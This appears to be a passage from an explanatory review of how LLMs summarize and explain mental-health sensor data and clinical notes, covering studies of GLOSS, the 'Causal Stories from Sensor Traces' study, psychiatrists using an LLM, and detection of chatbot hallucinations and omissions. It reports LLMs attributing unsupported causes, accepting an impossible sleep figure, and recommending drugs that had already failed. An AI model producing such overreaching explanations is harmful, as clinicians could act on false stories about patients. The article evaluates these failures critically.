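GLOSS correctly answered 87.9% of a sample of about 60 factual questions, and the retrieval system correctly answered 29.3%. But when Choube and colleagues asked GLOSS 210 questions three times each, it gave consistent answers to only 66.2% of them. The answers often differed because a question had more than one reasonable meaning. For example, GLOSS determined the day on which a person was most mobile by counting steps in one run and by measuring distance travelled in another.

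Choube and colleagues counted an answer as right if it followed from the definition GLOSS had chosen, so two different answers to the same question could both be correct. For a psychologist, the choice of definition can matter more than the arithmetic. A patient who now drives to his mother's house every day instead of walking in the park has become more mobile by one definition and less mobile by the other. Asking the question twice may reveal that GLOSS chose between definitions, but two identical answers don't prove that it chose well. The test used questions from seven researchers, and no clinicians took part.

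### Causes the sensors didn't record

*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how often LLMs explain such data with causes the data don't support. The study used 829 days on which American college students moved, slept or felt unusually badly by their own standards. Three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, generated 14,922 explanations, covering each day several times with different instructions and amounts of data.

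Many of them described the day correctly and then attributed it to stress, fatigue, a disrupted routine or social withdrawal. Four cases show the range:

| Data for the day | LLM's explanation |
|---|---|
| Almost no activity, 13.9 hours of sleep | Stated that the cause was unclear, then suggested several anyway |
| 25.67 hours of sleep, labelled as a bad night | Treated the figure as real and offered possible causes |
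| Mood of 4 against a usual 10, 11 hours of sleep, no activity data | Used the wider context to build a plausible story about the student's wellbeing |
| Almost no activity, 11.7 hours of sleep | Compared the day with earlier ones and named no cause |

The second case is a good reason to look at raw data. Sleeping for more than 25 hours in a day is impossible, so the figure probably came from a processing error. The error would be obvious to a clinician who opened the chart, but one who read only the explanation might ask the student about stress.

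Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each explanation on 16 yes-or-no questions about different kinds of overreach. When the models were asked only to explain the day, their explanations had between two and three faults on average. Depending on the dataset, the judge found a fault 30–39% of the time on questions about unsupported causes, 23–26% on those about unjustified confidence, and 17–22% on those about claims regarding the student's mental state or health. The models almost never got the order of events wrong.

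These rates count explanations that go beyond the data, some of which may still be true. The student may well have been stressed, but nobody knows. The standard is also strict, because even "this could reflect fatigue" counts as a fault if nothing in the data points to fatigue. A psychologist might welcome that as an idea to raise with the patient. The judge's verdicts are uncertain, since two of the researchers rated 100 explanations by hand and agreed only 75% of the time on whether an explanation overreached at all.

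Giving the LLMs more data didn't reliably reduce overreach. In all three datasets, GPT-5-nano overreached slightly more with the fullest data than with the least. An LLM that sees a list of deadlines can attribute a student's bad night to them, even if the student finished the work a week early. Instructions to stay within the evidence helped more, reducing GPT-5-nano's overreach score by about 60% but Qwen's by only 6–18%.

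Zhu and colleagues didn't show the explanations to any readers, so we don't know who would have objected to them. There is one small sign that clinicians can object to unsupported explanations. In an early draft, MIND linked bad sleep and low mood to "digital rumination", but a phone can only record that someone was using it at night, not that they were brooding. A clinician reviewing the drafts asked for more descriptive wording, and the designers changed their software. However, that clinician was looking for problems with the text and had no patient waiting.

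### Sixty psychiatrists, with and without an LLM

Wang and colleagues measured how well clinicians worked with an LLM. Twenty junior, 20 intermediate and 20 senior psychiatrists diagnosed patients, ruled out similar conditions and recommended drugs, with and without an LLM's help. Two specialists scored the answers.

| | Score without LLM | Score with LLM | Minutes per case without LLM | Minutes per case with LLM |
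|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 22.85 | 26.25 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Intermediate | 26.35 | 27.9 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Senior | 29.0 | 30.2 | 8.7 | 6.7 |

Only the juniors' scores improved significantly. With the LLM, they did about as well as the intermediate group did without it, and took less time. The juniors had often overlooked part of the patient's history. One hadn't noticed that a patient had taken an adequate dose of an antidepressant for six months with little benefit. An LLM that lists past treatments can prevent such a mistake.

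In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked LLMs to reason step by step before recommending a drug. The models summarized the earlier treatments accurately but then tended to recommend drugs from the record that hadn't worked well. A psychiatrist who had just confirmed that the summary was right might be less inclined to question the recommendation below it.

Wang and colleagues don't report separate scores for cases in which the LLM was wrong, so the juniors' average gain of 3.4 points doesn't show whether they caught its errors. They could have gained 3.4 points on every case, or gained six points on eight cases out of ten and lost seven on the other two. In the second situation, the LLM would still be useful overall, but the juniors would be following it into serious errors. The time saved is equally hard to interpret, because a junior who stops checking also finishes sooner.

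In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs and colleagues gave 220 mental health prescribers advice, some of it wrong, on choosing antidepressants for patients described in short texts. The advice was labelled as coming from a machine-learning system, not an LLM. Overall, it didn't significantly improve how well the clinicians' choices matched an expert consensus. Clinicians made worse choices when they saw wrong advice with a short, easily understood explanation than when they had no advice. The result resembles that for doctors in general medicine who saw wrong LLM output. But an LLM can write a longer and more personal explanation, which might mislead clinicians more or give them more chances to notice the error.

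### Clinicians who scored below the public

In one study, mental health professionals were worse than people without training at detecting hallucinations and omissions. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of replies by mental health chatbots for *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*. Clinicians, administrators, patients and caregivers labelled the replies. Each label required either agreement among three people from different groups or a ruling by a senior expert. About 2% of the replies contained a hallucination and 3.7% an omission.

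Hussain and colleagues then tested how well individuals could match these labels. They measured this with the F1 score, which falls with both missed errors and false alarms.

| Group | People | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 15 | 0.667 |
| Patients | 17 | 0.623 |
| Care partners | 4 | 0.556 |
| Licensed providers | 9 | 0.426 |
| Mental health researchers | 9 | 0.406 |

Hussain and colleagues suggest that personal experience of mental illness helps people judge these replies. That can't be the whole explanation, because the general public scored highest. The table includes only 54 of the 233 participants (the analysis also included one administrator). Hussain and colleagues removed everyone who scored below 0.2, some of whom had scored zero because none of the replies they saw contained an error. Errors are so rare that someone who reads 50 replies has a 37% chance of never seeing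 a hallucination, and catching a single error by luck can change a score substantially.

Professionals may also have applied a different standard from the mixed group that set the labels. A therapist might accept a reply that doesn't mention medication, while a patient might call it an omission. That would lower the therapist's score even if the therapist had missed nothing. The study is therefore poor evidence that clinicians are bad at finding errors, and it doesn't support the assumption that a licence makes someone good at finding them.

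F1 scores are also hard to compare between studies because they depend on how common errors are. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of good replies would score 0.52 if 2% of the replies contained errors, but 0.81 if half of them did.

LLMs also had trouble with these replies, and were right only about half the time when asked directly whether one was faulty. Hussain and colleagues got better results by having an LLM rate narrower features, such as contradictions and vague wording, and training a conventional classifier on the ratings. The classifier scored 0.717 for hallucinations and 0.637 for omissions.

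In the paper's example of an omission, a user mentions thoughts of self-harm and the chatbot suggests talking to a friend, but doesn't give a crisis line or recommend professional help. A trained reader can tell what is missing just by reading the reply, but finding what a summary of a patient's month leaves out takes more than reading the summary.

### The panic attack, the remark and the bad sleep

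A tool like MIND would help most in exposing the invented panic attack in the psychologist's summary. She could click on the statement and see within seconds if there was no passage behind it. If the LLM attached a real passage that didn't quite fit, such as one in which the patient felt tense in a meeting, she would have to read it carefully. The clinician who trusted AI fully might not click at all.

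The same tool would do little to reveal that a summary had left out the patient's remark that his family would be better off without him, because a missing statement has no link to click on. MIND's recap of earlier sessions draws only on the notes of the most recent one, so it would leave out this remark, from the second of four sessions, though the remark would still be in the full notes. An LLM that searched all four sets of notes could also overlook it. In PsychBench, models that could take in long texts answered least accurately when the relevant detail lay 20–40% of the way through the record. A remark from the second session could easily fall in that range, though the models tested are now old.

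A clinic could have software search every patient's notes for signs of suicide risk and display the passages it found, including any that didn't fit the summary. A search for the word "suicide" would miss this remark, so the software would need an LLM to recognize what the patient meant. If the LLM found the remark, the psychologist could read it herself, but if it didn't, a line reading "no signs of risk found" could reassure her more than an ordinary summary would.

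Opening the data might even make the claim about sleep more convincing. The clinician would see the patient's sleep falling and his depression score rising in the same week, and both charts would be correct. But they couldn't show which came first, because the wristband recorded sleep every night while he filled out the questionnaire only once a week. An LLM instructed to stay within the evidence might instead have written, "Sleep and mood both worsened in the third week, when he separated from his wife." She could confirm each part in the notes and ask him about the rest.
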